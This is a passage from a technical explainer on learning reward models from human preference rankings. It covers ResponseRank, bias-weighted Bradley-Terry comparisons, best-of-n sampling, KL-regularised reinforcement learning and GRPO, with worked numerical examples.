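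*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, there may be no single reward that explains their choices. The learned reward then depends partly on which comparisons the annotators saw.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

An order does not show how much better one response is than another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to recover this from additional evidence, such as how quickly someone chose. Their method sorts comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, and then trains the reward gaps to follow that order. For m comparisons with gaps g₁ to gₘ between the winner's reward and the loser's, the loss is

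−Σ ln[exp(gᵢ) / (exp(gᵢ) + … + exp(gₘ) + 1)]

This is the Plackett-Luce loss with comparisons in place of responses. The extra 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last, so the loss pushes every gap to be positive. With a single comparison, it becomes the Bradley-Terry loss.

Some people respond faster than others, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as choices by the same annotator. In simulations, it matched the results of Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. But Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times did not help on MultiPref, a data set in which four people judged each pair of responses. They suggest this was because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which added to the recorded time.

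Agreement between the four annotators worked better. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points, and matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. However, each pair needs several annotators, and agreement doesn't always reflect strength of preference, since an even split can mean that nobody cares or that two groups care a great deal. When annotators stated the strength of their preferences, the gain was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

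For ranked responses, it would make sense to compare first-pick times only with each other, because they include most of the reading time. The method might then improve the estimated gaps, but it would not remove any effect of earlier picks on later ones.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each comparison a weight that depends on how trustworthy it looks:

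P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(r(A) − r(B))])

β = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(θ − D)])

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. A small β means the choice reveals little about the rewards.

Suppose three people choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct one, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5. If the judge gives D = 0.8 for the biased choices and 0.2 for the correct one, the values of β are 0.05 and 0.95. With equal weights, the biased answer would lead by 1.1. With these weights, the correct answer leads by about 2.6, so the judge's scores have reversed the majority's choice.

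Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with simulated labels that favored the biased answer three times out of four. After reinforcement learning with the new weights, the language model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With the same fixed weight for every comparison, it was correct about 1.8% of the time. The gains depended on how well the judge detected each type of bias. The 21 types it detected with more than 85% accuracy all improved by over 80 points compared with fixed weights, while the four it detected less than 55% of the time hardly improved.

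These questions had known correct answers, and the experiment did not use real annotators. On matters of taste, a judge could easily mistake an unusual preference for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model reinterprets what people chose. A judge could in principle look for picks that a decoy had influenced, but they did not test this.

### When the correction changes the result

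Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to use a reward model: sample several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so if noisy later picks shrink all the gaps between rewards without changing their order, best-of-n makes the same choices.

A context effect matters here only if it reverses the order of two responses, which happens mostly when their scores are close. If the scores and context shifts in the random food survey by Corrêa and colleagues follow normal distributions, the shifts would reverse about 4% of pairs. There is no comparable estimate for people ranking responses.

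However, the top responses in a large sample are often close, and a large sample is also more likely to contain a poor response with an undeservedly high reward. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that with some reward models, best-of-n results on a coding benchmark got considerably worse as the number of samples grew. If the reward model reads the whole set, adding one more losing response can also change which response wins.

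Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between rewards. The usual objective, which Tang and Feng set out, is the expected reward minus τ times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The objective is highest when the starting probability of each response is multiplied by exp(reward/τ) and the resulting values are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger gap therefore makes the language model favor the higher-reward response more strongly.

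In the earlier example of noisy second picks, the true scores were 2, 1 and 0, while Plackett-Luce estimated 1.58, 0.60 and 0. With τ = 0.5, training should multiply the odds of B over C by 7.4, but with the estimated scores it multiplies them by only 3.3. Reducing τ to 0.3 would correct the odds of B over C, but training would then multiply the odds of A over B by about 26 instead of 7.4. Changing τ can correct an error that scales all the gaps by the same factor, but not one that affects only some of them.

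The gaps between rewards matter most when the outcome is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose a good outcome is worth 2, a mediocre one 1 and a catastrophe −3. If the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, its expected reward is 1.5, which is better than the safe action's 1. If a catastrophe is worth −10 instead, the expected reward falls to 0.8 and the safe action is better, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same. In small tests on simulated control tasks, reward models trained with ResponseRank generally led to better behavior, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

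Some reinforcement-learning methods discard part of this information. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. The division removes any error in the overall scale of the rewards for that prompt, but not errors in the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

Other methods replace the reward model's gaps entirely. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a method that turns a ranking of four responses into rewards of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, however far apart the responses were. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses each response's win rate within its group and allows ties. If A comes first, B and C tie and D comes last, their rewards before centering are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With either method, correcting the gaps would change the rewards only if it also changed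 the order or the ties.

Because GRPO compares responses within a group, it can also use a reward that is meaningful only within that group. Yang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on groups of four responses, scored by a reward model that reads all four together. The trained model's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose by 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 points when the reward model read each response separately. They credit the direct comparison between responses, but the joint reward model was also more accurate in their earlier tests, and that alone may explain the difference.
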